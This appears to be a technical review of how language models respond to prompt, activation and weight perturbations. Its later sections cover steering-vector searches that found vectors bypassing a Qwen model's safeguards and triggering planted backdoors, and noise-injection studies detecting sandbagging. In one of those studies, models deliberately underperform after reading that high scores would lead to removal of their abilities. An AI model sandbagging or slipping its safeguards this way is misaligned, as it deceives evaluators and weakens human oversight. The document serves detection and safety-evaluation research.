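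*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats the model as a mathematical function and explains its sensitivity with a Taylor expansion, which approximates the response near one prompt with a straight line. This is the small-pulse method of system identification. The approximation should work best when two prompts produce similar numbers inside the model, but paraphrases may not.

Chosen changes do more damage than random ones in text too. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares HotFlip, which uses the network's calculations to select harmful replacement tokens, with random replacements in the same positions. The chosen tokens did more damage on average in all six models, whether they replaced 5% or 30% of the text. Backdoors that only an exact input triggers are an extreme case, since random rewording would almost never produce that input.

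Researchers have also adapted smoothing to text by using word substitutions instead of noise. *CluCERT* (2025) filters out substitutions that change the meaning before calculating its guarantee, and notes that such uses of smoothing remain limited. Such a guarantee covers the permitted substitutions, so it may not apply when a user rearranges a whole sentence.

### Layouts, scoring and typing errors

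Early studies found that trivial changes to a prompt could have large effects. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and the separators between parts. They drew ten layouts at random for each of 53 tasks and compared accuracy under the best and worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the gap reached 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B. Testing more layouts could only have widened these gaps. Changing the layout could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one layout, the other led by at least 2 points under a different layout about 14% of the time.

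Part of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Many tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answer options, or search its answer for an exact pattern, so they can mark a correct answer wrong because of its phrasing. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues gave seven models the same questions under twelve prompt templates and scored the answers both with these rigid methods and with another language model as judge. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Hua and colleagues concluded that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models.

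Their own check by human markers supports a more mixed conclusion. The markers assessed answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all twelve templates. For 27% of the questions, the answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. On a set of very hard science questions, that share was 48%. Gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average. The software always picked the most probable token, so random sampling does not explain the changes. A stable average helps someone comparing models, but a tester looking for latent instabilities needs to know which individual answers changed.

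A judge is also a measuring instrument and can be faulty. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether features of 50 judge prompts, such as length or layout, predicted how well different models agreed in their verdicts. None did so better than chance, so testers have no simple rule for writing a reliable judge prompt. The software around a model can also cause problems. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that requiring a particular output format barely reduced the performance of GPT-5.4-nano and two other newer commercial models. But when software forced GPT-5.4-nano to follow the rules of one such format at every token, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points.

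Typing errors still substantially reduce the accuracy of more recent models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one character in 10% of the words in questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% when they replaced letters with neighbouring keys, and to 85.8% when they swapped adjacent letters. In its thinking mode, where the model works through a problem before answering, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8% and 81.8% respectively. Fillers such as "um", which they tested on smaller models, had almost no effect, like the gas flows in the 1966 chamber.

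Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to misspelt words breaking into unfamiliar tokens. Their direct comparison is weak evidence for this. On 500 mathematics questions, accuracy was 64.2% with wrong-key typos and 66.2% with harmless padding that added the same number of tokens. That gap is about as large as the statistical error of either figure. A separate analysis of 4,160 examples gives better support, because correct answers became wrong more often when more words were split.

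Some of the loss may come from typing errors that change the problem itself, rather than from fragility in the model. Damaged numbers were the main source of failures on one set of school mathematics problems. If a typing error turns 15 into 16, the correct answer may change too, and no reader could recover the original number. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) also found larger losses on reasoning tasks than on classification, where the surrounding words may make up for a damaged one.

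Average accuracy declined steadily as the share of altered words rose from 5% to 30%, but individual questions may still have sharp thresholds. If questions fail at different points, such as one at the second typing error and another at the ninth, the average over a thousand questions will fall smoothly. To find the thresholds, a tester has to follow each question separately as errors accumulate.

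*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of disturbance on six multiple-choice benchmarks. In the samples checked, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the information needed to answer them. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of each kind.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | Llama 3.1 8B |
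|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Extra marks around the prompt badly affected the small Llama model but had little effect on the two commercial models. All three lost accuracy when words changed. A single kind of disturbance changed the ranking of six openly available models in 63% of cases. Pairs of disturbances could reduce the accuracy of another small model, Qwen3-8B, by up to about 45%, far more than either did alone, so testing one disturbance at a time would have understated the risk.

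A change of layout can also be harmless until a prompt contains many instructions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave models long lists of instructions in different layouts. With 40 or 80 instructions, the layout changed how well most models followed them by no more than about 2.5 points, and by half a point or less for Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini Flash was the exception, losing up to 18 points, but only with 40 or more instructions. A tester who used only short prompts would have missed this threshold, which rocket engineers would have looked for by changing the operating conditions.

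### Instability or measurement noise

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, whatever the wording. A tester who tries ten wordings once each will see about five right answers. The model will look extremely sensitive to wording, although the wording has no effect. The tester would discover this only by running the original prompt repeatedly.

Romanou and colleagues divided the variance in correctness into two parts:

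V = V_item + V_prompt

V_item measures how much the model's accuracy differs between questions, and V_prompt measures how much its correctness varies across versions of the same question. V_prompt is the average of p(1 − p) over all questions, where p is the fraction of a question's versions that the model answers correctly. If the model always gets five of ten questions right, always gets two wrong, and gets three right half the time, V is 0.2275 and V_prompt is 0.075, or 33% of V. In the experiments, V_prompt's share was above 25% for the commercial models and roughly half for most of the others. The researchers ran each version only once, so they treat these shares as upper limits, since some of the variation may be ordinary randomness.

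That randomness can be large or small for the same set of outputs, depending on what the tester measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) ran prompts many times and scored the outputs for originality and fluency. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in originality, and differences between runs of the same prompt explained 11%. For fluency, the figures were 4% and 34%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives formulas that separate the randomness in a model's answers from the randomness in which questions a test includes.

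Agents vary between runs even when the prompt stays the same. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times with the original prompt and also in five paraphrases. They scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low throughout, even though the researchers had turned off random token selection wherever the model allowed it. Small numerical differences in the hardware can change a token, and in an agent the effects can build up over many steps.

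Most of these agents coped well when the researchers made a fifth of tool calls fail, but paraphrased instructions reduced the accuracy of some models considerably. The paraphrase measure is average accuracy with paraphrasing divided by average accuracy without it, capped at 1. Because it compares averages, it can miss tasks that consistently fail under one wording if another wording fixes equally many.

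Averaging over many rewordings of a prompt reduces scatter but cannot remove a consistent shift. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found that sampling answers across paraphrases made a model's confidence match its accuracy better, with no loss of accuracy. But *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) found that random changes with no effect on meaning also shift the model's internal outputs in a consistent direction. Correcting for this shift recovered a substantial part of the lost performance, which is good evidence that scatter alone did not cause the loss.

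*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) compares the problem to a psychological test with two versions that should give the same result. It cites cases in which changes such as relabeling the options altered a model's answers more than 70% of the time, far beyond what psychologists accept as measurement error. The comparison works only if the versions are equivalent, so *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires every version to keep the same task, answer format and scoring method.

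Rewording tests can also examine what a model chooses to do, which is closer to the harmful behaviour that defines a latent instability. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes dilemmas such as whether to rescue a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat from the rain. Another model rewrote the prompts, two judges checked their meaning, and the researchers ran 262 rewritten prompts four times each. The main results held, but the researchers warn that this does not rule out effects from arbitrary rewording.

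Rewording and misspelling are plausible disturbances, but few of these studies show a latent instability in the full sense. Most report average accuracy on test questions, where a wrong answer harms no one. A stronger case would be a medical question that a model answers safely in 30 out of 30 runs and dangerously in 30 out of 30 after a harmless rephrasing. If the model gave dangerous answers in 15 runs before the rephrasing and 16 after, repeating the original question would have been enough to reveal the problem.

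A tester who searches for such cases will also find false ones. Checking 1,000 questions in five paraphrases each takes 5,000 comparisons. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, about 250 would look significant by chance. The tester should therefore rerun every suspicious pair of wordings and judge it only by the new runs.

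## Disturbing activations inside language models

Activations are the best place in a language model for something like a bomb test, because a tester can change them by arbitrarily small amounts, which isn't possible with the words of a prompt. The tester chooses the layer, token, direction and size of the disturbance, then lets the rest of the network run as usual.

In most language models, each token has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads the list and adds its result to it, so a vector a tester adds at one layer stays in the sum unless later layers cancel it. A layer has an attention block, which uses information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token separately.

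The simplest disturbance replaces the activation h with h + αv, as in steering. If v has length 1, α is the length of the disturbance. Adding a vector also changes the length of the activation, so many researchers rotate h instead:

h(θ) = h cos θ + ‖h‖ u sin θ

Here u is the part of v at right angles to h, rescaled to length 1. A rotation by θ moves the activation by 2‖h‖ sin(θ/2), so a 40-degree rotation moves it by 68% of its length.

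The tester plots the effect of the disturbance against α or θ. One measure of the effect is the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed activations at a late layer. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the output probabilities:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

pᵢ is the probability of token i without the disturbance and qᵢ is its probability with it. D is zero if nothing changes. If there are only two possible tokens and the likelier one falls from 0.80 to 0.74, D is 0.01. If it falls to 0.31, D is about 0.5.

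### Plateaus around real activations

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. They gave it 10-token pieces of web text and rotated the last token's activation in random directions after the first layer. The output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, and they call this flat stretch an activation plateau. When they started from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same averages and correlations as real ones, the probabilities changed as soon as the rotation began. The plateau was therefore specific to activations the model itself produces.

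In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved an activation in a straight line from its value for one prompt to its value for another. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in", the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped, and then stayed close to that of the second. When the prompts had similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed steadily. They plotted each change as a share of the total change, so a steady line for similar prompts may represent only a small change.

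They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on OLMo and Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights. In untrained models the curve was almost straight. The jump became sharper with training and was sharper in larger models.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the jump between them. The flatness of a curve therefore depends heavily on how many layers lie between the disturbance and the measurement, and testers should report that number with the result. The plateaus disappeared when the researchers held the outputs of the MLP blocks constant, but hardly changed when they did the same for the attention blocks.

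Later work has found plateaus in larger models too. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports them in six models of 1.7 to 9 billion weights. One was Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named the Gemma family as an exception. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) covers Llama, OLMo and Qwen models of about 8 billion weights. It reports that the layers draw together points near a real activation and spread out points at about 90 degrees from it. None of these studies covers the largest commercial models, whose activations outsiders cannot access.

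The sharp edge of a plateau resembles the subcritical threshold of a rocket chamber, so tests that stay on the plateau reveal little about what happens beyond it.

### Which directions matter

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that a disturbance left the plateau sooner when it pointed towards another real activation than when it pointed towards an artificial one, which suggested that models are especially sensitive to directions that carry meaning. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison at layer 6 of GPT-2 small with about 2 million tokens and found a flaw in it. The direction from activation a to activation b is b − a, so a step along it also removes some of a. If a and b are equally long and at right angles, a step of length 1 moves 0.71 units backwards along a.

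Lee and Heimersheim therefore used the difference between two unrelated activations, b − c. Real and artificial activations then gave almost the same curve, a plateau followed by a roughly straight rise. Heimersheim later added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in its result on sensitive directions.

Random directions with the correlations of real activations changed the output more than directions drawn evenly from all possibilities. This helped to explain an earlier result about sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into a few recognisable components. Their small reconstruction errors had seemed to disturb GPT-2 far more than random vectors of the same length. The errors at layer 6 had a fairly ordinary effect compared with the more realistic random directions, although results varied between layers. A control disturbance should therefore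 match the statistics of the disturbance under test as well as its size.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found better evidence that some directions are special. They computed each meaningful direction by averaging the difference in activations over at least 30 pairs of matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They used only the part of each direction at right angles to the activation, which avoids the earlier flaw. They then tested whether two directions had more effect separately than in a mixture.

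Suppose that an amount a₁ of one direction, or b₁ of the other, is just enough to leave the plateau. The researchers found that a mixture of amounts a and b reached the edge when

(a/a₁)^p + (b/b₁)^p = 1

If p is 2, a mixture leaves the plateau as easily as either direction alone. If p is larger, the mixture has to be stronger than a disturbance along one direction, by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p) for an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions.

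In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 for the directions from matched sentences and 2.03 to 2.05 for three kinds of control. An even mixture would therefore need to be about 6% larger than a single meaningful direction, compared with about 1% or less for the controls. In the other five models, p was also above 2. The effect is consistent but small, perhaps partly because the directions were only approximate. In a toy network with known meaningful directions, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the disturbances away from those directions.

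Single directions differed much more from each other. By one measure, the most responsive changed the output about 70 times as much as the least responsive. The researchers abandoned a single threshold for all directions because some never reached it and others crossed it almost immediately. Length alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a perturbation disturbs the model, much as charge weight was a poor measure of how much a bomb disturbed combustion.

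### Why a disturbance dies out

A disturbance can fade partly because of normalization. Most models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each block, so the disturbance's effect on the block depends on its size relative to the whole activation. Real activations generally become longer from layer to layer. If an activation becomes four times as long while the disturbance stays the same, the disturbance falls from 20% of the activation's length to 5%.

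Rescaling also limits the effect of very large disturbances. As α increases, the rescaled activation approaches the direction of v, so beyond some point increasing α further hardly changes the rescaled input to the next block. Finlayson and colleagues observed that the contribution of the layers approached a constant as α grew. The waves from the largest bombs in the 1966 study levelled off similarly.

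However, normalization does not fully explain plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim tested a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had retrained after replacing normalization with a linear operation, and the plateaus were almost identical. That model was originally trained with normalization, so a network that had never used it might behave differently.

When researchers remove one part of a model, later parts can also make up for the loss, which is called self-repair. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites McGrath and colleagues (2023) and Rushing and Nanda (2024) as having observed self-repair in attention layers. Because of self-repair, someone who removes a component and sees no change may wrongly conclude that the component did nothing.

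Patrawala and colleagues found a related effect in undamaged models. In five of the seven model families they studied, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer partly replaced it, especially early in the network.

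They also calculated which directions a layer corrects. For a small disturbance Δ, the layer adds approximately JΔ, where J is a matrix describing the layer's local response. If Δ lies along a direction for which JΔ = λΔ, the total becomes (1 + λ)Δ. A λ of −1 cancels the disturbance, 0 leaves it unchanged, and 0.5 enlarges it by 50%. Where the correction occurred, the strongest components of the previous layer's contribution had λ values mostly near −1 and, less often, near 0.5, so a disturbance can shrink overall while part of it grows.

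About 3,000 of the 4,096 values calculated for Llama 3.1 8B were negative. Most of a random vector therefore lies along directions that the layer weakens, so random disturbances are particularly likely to fade.

The correction became less effective when the researchers more than doubled the previous layer's contribution. They suggest this may be why steering often needs extreme strengths, up to ten times the highest value a component normally reaches. A tester who stops at a moderate strength may mainly be measuring how much the next layer can cancel.

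This correction cannot fully explain plateaus either. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the correction in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, but GPT-2 has clear plateaus, and Janiak and colleagues reported similar results for Phi.

Good damping is less reassuring in a language model than it was in a rocket engine, because recovery from an added vector does not show that the model would resist a prompt that pushes it in the same direction. An added vector makes one layer inconsistent with the layers before it, and later layers may correct the mismatch. A prompt affects every layer from the start, so there may be no mismatch to correct.

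Averages can also hide failures. Lee and Heimersheim averaged their curves over all 2 million tokens and noted that individual curves were less clear-cut. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) reports that steering vectors work on average but that their effects vary between inputs and are unreliable for many behaviours.

### When the effect outlasts the disturbance

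Most of these experiments measured a single pass, so they could not show whether a disturbance had lasting effects. Finlayson and colleagues describe something closer to a triggered instability. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the activations of refusals and of ordinary answers lie in separate regions. The researchers asked the model a harmless question and moved only the activation of the reply's first token into the refusal region. The model refused to answer, and the undisturbed activations of the following tokens also fell in that region.

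The disturbance started this behaviour but did not have to continue for the behaviour to persist. The model may have kept refusing because of the words it had already written, or because later tokens could still use the disturbed token's stored activations. A tester could separate these explanations by giving the same opening words to an undisturbed copy of the model. If that copy also refused, the text alone would be enough to sustain the refusal.

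Finlayson and colleagues call such regions basins. They use the word more loosely than in "basin of attraction", because a single pass has no feedback loop. They identified the regions by measuring how much a short series of layers, such as layers 16 to 19, drew neighbouring points together or spread them apart.

To test whether these regions affect behaviour, they steered a Llama model from English to Chinese. With a single vector length, tuned on 1,000 activations from Wikipedia, the most probable next token was Chinese 74.8% of the time on text from other websites. When they chose a length for each activation that would place it in the middle of the Chinese region, the figure rose to 77.9%. Choosing the best length for each token by trial gave 82.4%. The improvement is modest, but it shows that the same vector length can be too small for one activation and too large for another.

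### States that no text produces

A large vector can also cause the opposite error by putting the model in a state that no real input would produce. Its behaviour in that state may be alarming but irrelevant to ordinary use.

This can happen even when every number in the activation is normal by itself. Suppose that all natural activations of some kind lie within a distance of 1 from their centre. Two of them are at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), measured from the centre, so each is 0.91 away. A researcher who copies the first number of the first activation into the second creates (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 away and outside the natural range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, under this assumption, copying individual numbers between activations is certain to create such states if researchers try enough combinations.

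One remedy is to measure how unusual the disturbed activation is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score the answers of language models, uses the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the activation, μ is the average of ordinary activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how their numbers vary together. The library flags activations with a distance above 2. It classes a flagged activation as harmless if it changes the result by less than 10% of the difference under study, and as potentially misleading otherwise. Without further rescaling, an ordinary activation of 4,096 numbers typically has a distance of about 64, so testers should first check how many undisturbed activations the threshold would flag.

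An activation can pass this check and still be unrealistic. Finlayson and colleagues created artificial activations with the same averages and covariances as real ones, so this distance could not separate the two groups. But real activations usually became longer through the layers, while the artificial ones often became shorter. At the best layer of each model, this difference separated the two groups with a score of 0.965 to 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

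In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from components that a sparse autoencoder had found. These resembled real activations more closely when the researchers also copied the statistics of how the components occur together, but still lacked the usual plateaus. Testers could therefore use plateaus and changes in length as additional checks.

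In the Llama model, artificial activations gradually came to resemble real ones as they passed through more layers, so an unrealistic starting state doesn't always lead to an unrealistic result. But this resemblance does not prove that real text could have led the model to the same state. The most direct evidence would be an ordinary prompt that produces the same behaviour.

### Searching for a vector that does something

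Random vectors rarely point in a dangerous direction, so Mack and Turner used a computer to search for better ones. Their method, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024), adds a vector v at an early layer and adjusts it to change a later layer as much as possible. In a simple form, the search maximizes

Σₜ ‖zₜ(v) − zₜ(0)‖², with ‖v‖ = R

where zₜ(v) is the activation of token t at the later layer and R is the chosen length. The computer starts with a random vector and improves it in small steps, much as it adjusts weights during training. Different starting points lead to different vectors, and the researchers often required the vectors to be at right angles to one another to increase the variety. They did not specify what behaviour the search should find.

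If the length R is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most of the examples they tried, Mack and Turner found a length in between that gave fluent but different text. Their impression was that random vectors had no such length. At the lengths where trained vectors worked, random ones usually changed only the wording or nothing at all.

The search cannot rely entirely on infinitesimal disturbances. Mack also calculated promising directions from the curvature of the objective near v = 0, but none of those tested had an interesting effect at any length. A reader commenting on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* suggested that activation plateaus might explain this. On a plateau, the response to a tiny disturbance may be of little use in predicting which directions will matter once the disturbance is large enough to leave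 the plateau.

Even a trained vector often had no useful effect. The table shows the results of four tests on Qwen models.

| Test | Vectors trained | Vectors with a notable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B-Chat, one request that it normally refuses | 32 | 4 |
| Qwen-1.8B-Base, two planted behaviours | 100 | 3 for one behaviour, 2 for the other |
| Qwen-1.8B-Chat, the same two behaviours | 100 | 2 for one behaviour, 1 for the other |
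| Qwen-1.8B-Base, one arithmetic problem | 32 | 7 |

In the test with the refused request, most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal. Four did more: two made the model treat the request as part of a game, and two bypassed its safeguards. One of the game vectors also changed the model's answers to other questions. When asked how to tame a cat, the model explained how to do it in the video game Minecraft. It also gave wrong instructions for taming a wolf there, although the undisturbed model could give the right ones. The vector had therefore damaged some of the model's knowledge as well as changing the subject.

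To test the method on planted behaviours, the researchers trained each model to solve arithmetic problems normally but respond strangely to two particular sums. One sum made it praise cheese, and the other made it repeat a hostile phrase. The search used a single ordinary problem that contained neither trigger, yet it found vectors that produced both behaviours. This is good evidence that the method can expose behaviours that a tester has not specified.

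The test was also favourable because the researchers knew what they had planted and adjusted the search settings by hand. They also report null results for subtler backdoors. If one vector in 100 reveals a behaviour and the vectors act like independent draws, a search with 32 vectors will miss the behaviour about 72% of the time.

The arithmetic test showed that the model already had the ability to calculate answers it would otherwise guess. The prompt contained an example that gave only the answer, which led the undisturbed model to guess, and it got 11% of similar problems right. Seven of the 32 vectors made it work through the problem step by step, and one of these raised its accuracy to 63%. The researchers trained that vector on one problem and tested it on others with different numbers, so it could not have supplied the answers.

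Such evidence helps with a commenter's objection that these vectors can put a model in states it never normally reaches, so they may show how someone could make the model work rather than how it does work. Another commenter noted that optimizing the input enough can make even an untrained network produce a chosen fact. This is less of a concern for Mack and Turner's search because it did not aim at any particular output, but it can still create unrealistic states.

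One proposal was to look for text that has the same effect as the vector. Someone replied that a search through text is so flexible that a match might prove little. The result would be more convincing if the text were plausible for a user to write.

Later searches were more efficient. Mack and Turner's *Deep causal transcoding* (2024) trains a small network to imitate how disturbances pass through ten or more layers, then takes steering vectors from its weights. Mack also reported results from a new search algorithm on a password-locked model, which performs well only if the prompt contains a password. One vector raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 3% to 23% without the password.

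*Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* describes a different method. It first trains small changes to a Qwen model's weights, then tries to extract a vector from each. Five of the 20 changes gave vectors with a clear and controllable effect.

The number of vectors a search finds is a poor measure of how many behaviours it has covered. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) started with a vector from Mack and Turner's method and generated hundreds more, all at right angles to each other but with very similar effects. A tester with 800 vectors might have explored only one behaviour. To measure coverage, the tester needs to group the vectors by how they change the model's behaviour, ideally on prompts that the search did not use.

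## Adding noise to weights to find concealed ability

Looking for sandbagging is easier in one respect than looking for unknown behaviours, because a successful disturbance should raise the model's test score. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried to raise it by adding random noise to the weights. Noise should only lower the score of a model that is already performing as well as it can. But it may raise the score of a sandbagging model, by disrupting whatever holds the score down before it ruins the ability itself. Rocket engineers wanted the engine to return to normal operation after a disturbance, whereas these testers hope to disrupt the model's normal operation, since that is what conceals the ability.

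The method depends partly on noise rarely improving an honest model. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, found some support for this by adding increasing noise to Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. Its accuracy on multiple-choice reasoning questions stayed between 88% and 90%, then collapsed. The method also requires the sandbagging to be more fragile than the ability it conceals, which is less certain. Noise may easily disrupt an instruction to fail, but it can also spoil any step of a long calculation.

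### The noise test

Tice and colleagues add a separate random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They usually raise σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, because the models become incoherent beyond that. One sweep tests about 100 noisy copies of the model, and a full test consists of five sweeps. The result is the improvement ratio:

φ = m/b

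Here b is the accuracy without noise and m is the best accuracy of any noisy copy.

Some experiments used a low-rank form of noise, which needs fewer random numbers. Ordinary noise for a 4,096-by-4,096 table of weights takes about 16.8 million random numbers. The low-rank form multiplies two random tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, which takes only 65,536. The product still changes every weight, but it acts only on the part of an activation that lies along eight random directions.

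The researchers made models underperform in three ways, the simplest of which was prompting. They told Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to answer about three quarters of the multiple-choice questions wrong, and told three Phi-3 models that the future of humanity depended on their failing.

They also tested two password-locked models. A locked model is a useful test case with a known fault, because the tester can use the password to measure its real ability.

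In the third setting, the researchers asked Mistral Large to do its best on school mathematics problems, but the files it read included a developers' note. According to the note, if the model scored above 5% in arithmetic, the developers would remove its mathematical knowledge and not deploy it. In the control version of the note, a low score would prevent deployment.

The table shows some of the improvement ratios. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, AI2 contains school science questions, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

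| Model and test | How it sandbagged | Honest ratio | Sandbagging ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, AI2 | prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B, WMDP | prompt | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | prompt | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Llama-3-8B, WMDP | prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | prompt | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B, WMDP | password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
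| Mistral Large, 30 GSM8K problems | incentive | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The sandbagging version had the higher ratio in every combination tested. A single sweep was usually enough to show the difference, since 82% of sweeps on sandbagging models gave a ratio above the corresponding honest model's highest. A simple classifier that used only the ratio was right 96% of the time on models left out of its training data.

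The sandbagging prompts were longer than the honest ones, which could have affected the results. To check this, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B prompts that differed only in the maximum percentage of answers it should get right. Noise improved its performance by more than 10% whenever that limit was below 70%, so prompt length does not explain the improvement.

### What a large ratio means

The ratio of 10.29 is large partly because Phi-3-medium's accuracy was so low before noise was added. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the model must have started at about 10% or less. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so noise that merely made the model guess would produce a ratio of at least 2.5 without restoring any ability.

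A score far below chance is strong evidence of concealed ability, because a model has to recognise the right answers to avoid them so reliably. In Gan and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 scored 1.2% when asked to perform at 20% of its ability. Such a low score makes a noise test unnecessary. Concealment is harder to detect when a model scores about as well as a plausible weaker model would.

The Mistral Large result is more convincing, even though it comes from only 30 problems. The model got two thirds of them right without noise, and two noisy copies got all 30. If noise had no effect and the answers were independent, the chance of a perfect run would be at most (2/3)³⁰, or about 1 in 190,000. The chance of at least one perfect run in 500 attempts would still be only about 1 in 400.

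In their reasoning, the two perfect copies did not mention the incentive in the developers' note, while other copies often gave it as a reason to answer wrongly. But the setting was sensitive to wording. When the researchers removed a phrase telling the model that its answers were being monitored, the model went back to full performance without any noise.

### The best of many runs

A tester who tries many noisy copies and keeps the best score will see an improvement even if the noise has no effect. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. The standard error of its score is 5 percentage points. The best of 20 independent runs is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the tester should expect a best score of about 59%. The improvement ratio is nearly 1.2, even though the model has no concealed ability. With 500 runs, the expected best score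 is about 65% and the ratio is 1.3.

The honest models in Tice and colleagues' experiments had ratios of only 1.00 to 1.14, even though each test used about 500 noisy copies. One likely reason is that the copies are not independent. Weak noise leaves most answers unchanged, and strong noise lowers the score. If only ten of the 100 answers are equally likely to be right or wrong under noise, and the rest stay fixed, the standard deviation of the score is 1.6 points instead of 5. The best of 500 copies then scores about 5 points above average, which gives a ratio of 1.1 for a model that starts at 50%.

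These ratios from honest models help check for selection bias, but they are an imperfect control because the sandbagging versions started from lower scores. A lucky gain of 4 points gives a ratio of 1.05 for a model at 80% and 1.10 for a model at 40%. For a model at 25%, the best of 500 independent runs on 100 questions would reach a ratio of about 1.5 by luck. The ratio of 1.18 for Llama-3-8B on WMDP is therefore weak evidence by itself, but selection is very unlikely to explain the ratio of 3.12 for the password-locked Mistral-7B. A fairer control would be a weaker honest model that starts from the same score as the model being tested.

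A simple remedy is to save the random seed that produced the best noisy copy, recreate that copy and test it on new questions. If its 59% was luck, it should score about 50% on 400 new questions, give or take 2.5 points. If the noise disrupted sandbagging, most of the gain should remain.

Tice and colleagues also tried up to 100 noise samples at a fixed strength, and the best score kept rising as they added samples. The rise alone is weak evidence of concealed ability, because taking the best of more runs can never lower the average result. The size of the gain is more informative, especially when the best noised copies approach the honest model's score.

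### A blind test

Tice and colleagues knew which models were sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested several detection methods under harder conditions. A red team prepared five models per game, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tasks. The study involved researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic.

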